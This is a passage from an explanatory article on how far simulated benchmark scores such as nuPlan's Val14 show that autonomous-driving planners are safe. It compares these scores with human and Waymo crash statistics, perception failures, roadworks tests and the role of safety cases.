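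Human drivers crash far less often. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared driverless taxis with human drivers in four cities. According to Smart Cities Dive, the human drivers had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or one every 396,000 km. At an average speed of 30 km/h, that is one every 13,000 hours. To show with the same confidence that a planner crashes no more often, a tester would need about 40,000 hours without a crash, 31 times the length of nuPlan's entire dataset.

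The comparison is rough. Val14's mix of scenarios doesn't match how common each type is on the road, and Dauner and colleagues describe the selection as challenging. The simulator also causes some collisions. Replayed human drives lose about 1% on the collision sub-score, although the original drives presumably ended without a crash. nuPlan counts scrapes too minor to be reported to the police. On the other hand, it counts only collisions attributed to the ego vehicle, while the human figure includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Together, these differences could change the result by a factor of ten or even a hundred, but the gap between a possible crash every 93 minutes and one every 13,000 hours is a factor of about 8,500.

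### Conditions outside the test

nuPlan's planners receive almost perfect information about their surroundings. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding random errors to the positions and sizes of other road users. They matched the errors to the differences between nuPlan's labels and those of a perception system working in real time. UrbanDriver's score in reactive traffic fell only from 67 to 64. But the errors merely moved or resized road users, and a real perception system can also miss one completely or report one that isn't there.

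Perception can fail much more badly when software moves to a different car. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a published detector, which finds other vehicles in camera images, on a vehicle with five cameras. Its mean average precision, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1, was 0.04, even with the correct camera positions. Adjusting the detector's built-in assumptions about camera height and frame rate, among other things, raised this to 0.42. A planner that scores 93 on Val14 would be of little use if its detector missed most of the traffic.

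The recordings also exclude night driving and heavy rain, and every planner gets an accurate, hand-annotated map. PDM-Closed depends heavily on the lane centerlines in this map, which roadworks can make wrong. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turned dashcam videos of work zones into simulated scenes and tested nuPlan planners on them for the usual 15 seconds. Scores were low even with no other traffic, so the layout of the work zones was enough to lower them. In one scene from Chicago, PDM-Closed barely moved forward, and Diffusion Planner veered into the coned-off area towards a parked truck, while PLUTO followed the human driver's route between the queue of traffic and the work zone. Training on work zones from a single city improved results across all 17 cities in the test, so a lack of training examples explains at least part of the problem.

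Rare events are missing mainly because the test is so short. If a driver meets a hazard once in 100 hours, there is a 95% chance it won't occur in 4.7 hours of randomly chosen driving. Searching the recordings for difficult moments helps, but only with hazards that the recordings contain and that someone thought to search for.

### Do simulated scores predict performance elsewhere?

Most studies of this question compare one simulation with another. Cao and colleagues, for example, found that NAVSIM's two-stage score agrees closely with nuPlan's closed-loop score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, which uses a different simulator and much longer drives. It collects published results for eight planners tested on both benchmarks.

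The rank correlation between NAVSIM's PDM Score and Bench2Drive's driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order on both. The older kind of open-loop measure is distance from the human path. For seven planners with published distances, its correlation with the driving score was only −0.36, which could be due to chance. A good distance measure would give a value near −1, since a smaller distance should mean better driving. So a score built from collisions, road edges and progress can give some indication of how well a planner drives in another simulator.

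Among the sub-scores, progress predicted the Bench2Drive ranking best, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. According to the paper, this is because very cautious planners do well on NAVSIM but badly on longer drives. Its main example is SafeDrive, which had the best collision, road-edge and time-to-collision results of the eight planners. It ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, a drop the paper attributes to timeouts and penalties for slow driving.

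The explanation is doubtful because the comparison uses Bench2Drive's own rules, which leave slow driving out of the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than either planner that overtook it on Bench2Drive, so it is an odd example of excessive caution. The low correlation for collisions also depends heavily on SafeDrive. Without that planner, the correlation rises from 0.45 to about 0.67. All eight planners avoided collisions in roughly 98 to 99.5% of NAVSIM's scenes, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores. The study therefore supports using the PDM Score to separate good planners from bad ones, but it is weak evidence that progress matters more than safety.

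A correlation across existing planners may also disappear once someone trains a planner to raise the score. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu and colleagues adapted a published planner to a new vehicle using 13.2 km of recorded downtown driving. They trained it first to imitate the human drivers and then to maximise a PDM-type score. The score rose from 0.70 to 0.81, but in closed-loop simulation the share of successful drives fell from 82% to 78% and the collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

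The team traced this to errors that build up through replanning, much as Qwen-Drive's did in playback. A slight tendency to start each plan at the wrong speed hardly affected the score, but the car repeated the error each time it replanned. The researchers then changed the training so that each plan started from the speed and position the previous one had produced, and they rewarded speed changes within the range of human driving. With this version, 95% of drives succeeded. These closed-loop results come from a simulator that generates video of the road ahead, so they don't show how the planner would perform on real roads.

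*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real drives through 138 intersections and 75 curves with simulations of the same scenes, using the same driving software in both. The correlation between simulation and road was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the middle of the lane.

They used this to get more out of each road test. Suppose that a developer has $n$ scenes with both a real result $F_i$ and a simulated result $G_i$, and another $k$ scenes with only a simulated result $G'_j$. The estimate of the average real result is

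$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j.$$

If the scenes driven on the road happened to be easier than usual, the simulator will show this, because its results there will be better than in the other $k$ scenes. The formula corrects the road average accordingly, and $\beta$ sets the size of the correction. With the best choice of $\beta$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between simulation and road, the variance of the estimate falls by the fraction

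$$\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2.$$

At the intersections, $k$ was 781 and the correlation for the distance to the nearest vehicle was 0.995, so the variance should fall by 84%; the measured reduction was 83%. Without the simulations, the team would have needed 807 real drives instead of 138 for the same precision. Within nuPlan, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between open-loop and closed-loop results for short times to collision at intersections. With that correlation, the reduction would have been only 16%.

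This is good evidence that a simulator can reproduce ordinary driving, but it doesn't validate nuPlan's score. The simulator was NVIDIA's own and rebuilt each scene from sensor data. The distance to the nearest vehicle depends heavily on how crowded a scene is, whoever is driving. The study tested only one version of the driving software, so it can't show whether simulation ranks different planners correctly. Luo and colleagues also say that their method estimates average performance, not the rare failures that matter most for safety. A simulator that never produces a crash can't help estimate how often the real car will crash.

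### Is caution safe on real roads?

The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that they had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there. The researchers left out freeways because Waymo did not use them at the time.

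Waymo publishes its own figures for a longer period. Its cars had covered 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The reduction depends strongly on the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
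| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |

Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. Cautious cars may brake or stop when the driver behind doesn't expect it. The table doesn't show whether this explains the crashes, because it doesn't separate those in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle from those in which it was hit.

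Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. Being hit from behind therefore makes up a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' mainly because Waymo's cars so rarely cause the other kinds. If caution provokes some of the crashes in which Waymo's cars are hit from behind, other factors more than offset them. Smoother driving might have reduced these crashes further.

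*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines the mix of crash types across all American operators that report to the federal government. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Teoh's figures imply a similar ratio of about 15 to 100, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared with human ones.

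Jang points out that the ratio would exaggerate the difference if abrupt braking led other drivers to hit driverless cars more often. He found no sign of this bias, since driverless cars in rear-end crashes had been standing still no more often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). This is a weak test, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the one behind hits it. The lower rate per mile in Teoh's study is better evidence.

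In other types of crash, Jang found clear evidence of driverless cars waiting. When two vehicles travelling in the same direction scraped sides, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, against 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. In crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. A stationary car is probably not to blame for most such crashes, but it may have stopped somewhere that other drivers did not expect.

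nuPlan's fault rules would hide this kind of problem, whereas Waymo's figures include crashes whoever was at fault. A benchmark meant to detect excessive caution would have to report collisions of this kind too, and would need simulated drivers realistic enough for them to mean something.

Some of the reduction in injuries is due to empty cars rather than to how the cars drive. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes had no passengers. In crashes above a minimum severity, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car, 44% of those in which the driverless car had passengers, and 66% of those involving a human-driven car. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in injuries per crash between driverless and human-driven cars, but they don't explain why there were fewer crashes.

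Waymo's record strongly supports keeping a distance, yielding and avoiding collisions, but it gives little support for never changing lanes. A taxi has to reach its passenger's destination, so it can't avoid lane changes the way a planner can in a 15-second nuPlan scenario. Waymo's cars still had 82% fewer injury crashes involving sideways contact than human drivers would have had. The record doesn't show how much of this safety comes from a cautious style and how much from better sensors or from never being drunk or tired.

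Caution also affects other road users in ways that crash rates don't measure, such as when a robotaxi blocks a lane without touching anyone. Jang's data contain an indirect sign of such obstruction. In 791 crashes, only the automated car needed towing, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Jang explains that operators collect cars that can't resume driving by themselves, even if the damage is slight.

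Tests with simulated traffic also hint at the drawbacks of caution. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained a network that can drive in several styles and used it to control the vehicles around the planner under test. On the random scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 55 among aggressive drivers and 48 among cautious ones. On the interactive scenarios, it scored 21 and 8. The other four planners also did worse among the cautious drivers. This is probably because the benchmark has a strict goal rule, and a planner reaches its goal less often when the vehicles around it are slow or waiting.

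### What developers use as safety evidence

Miles on the road are the most direct evidence, but a developer can only collect them after deciding that the car is safe enough to drive. Measuring rare outcomes also takes many miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. A developer would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its fleet does no worse. By then, it will usually have changed the software several times.

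Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough" before each software release, using a set of approval guidelines. It supports this process with a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case describes the system, the tests, the measures used and the results. Waymo says that its crash statistics are not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough. They come later and show whether the earlier judgement was right. One of Waymo's standards for avoiding collisions is a model of a sober human driver who is already looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver.

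UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, sets out what any developer's safety case should cover, not only Waymo's. The UN's guidance on validating automated driving combines simulation with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring of cars in service. In both, simulation is one source of evidence among several, and the developer has to show that the simulator is realistic enough for the purpose.

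A nuPlan result could in principle be a small part of a safety case, for example as a check that a new version of a planner hasn't lost a basic skill. It couldn't support a claim about the whole car, because nuPlan tests only the planner. Karnchanachari and colleagues present nuPlan as a testbed for comparing planners and don't offer its score as evidence that a car is ready for the road.

### Claims that a high score supports

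A large difference in Val14 scores is informative. If one planner scores 93 and another 50, the second is probably crashing or leaving the road in many scenarios. Small differences are much harder to interpret, because a one-point gap could come from about 11 scenarios that one planner fails completely and the other completes perfectly, or from much smaller losses spread over many more scenarios.

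| Claim about a planner that scores above 90 on Val14 | Does the score support it? |
|---|---|
| It follows lanes and keeps its distance in ordinary daytime traffic in nuPlan's four cities, with an accurate map and near-perfect labels | Yes, for most scenes of the 14 types |
| It drives better than a planner that scores 50 | Yes, under the same conditions |
| It drives better than a planner that scores one point less | Only if the lead persists in other scenarios and traffic |
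| It can change lanes when it needs to | No; this takes scenarios that require a lane change, as in interPlan |
| It can handle roadworks, or a city outside the dataset | No; it needs testing there |
| It crashes less often than a human driver | No; even a perfect run is thousands of times too short |
| A car that uses it is safe enough for public roads | No; this takes evidence about the whole vehicle |
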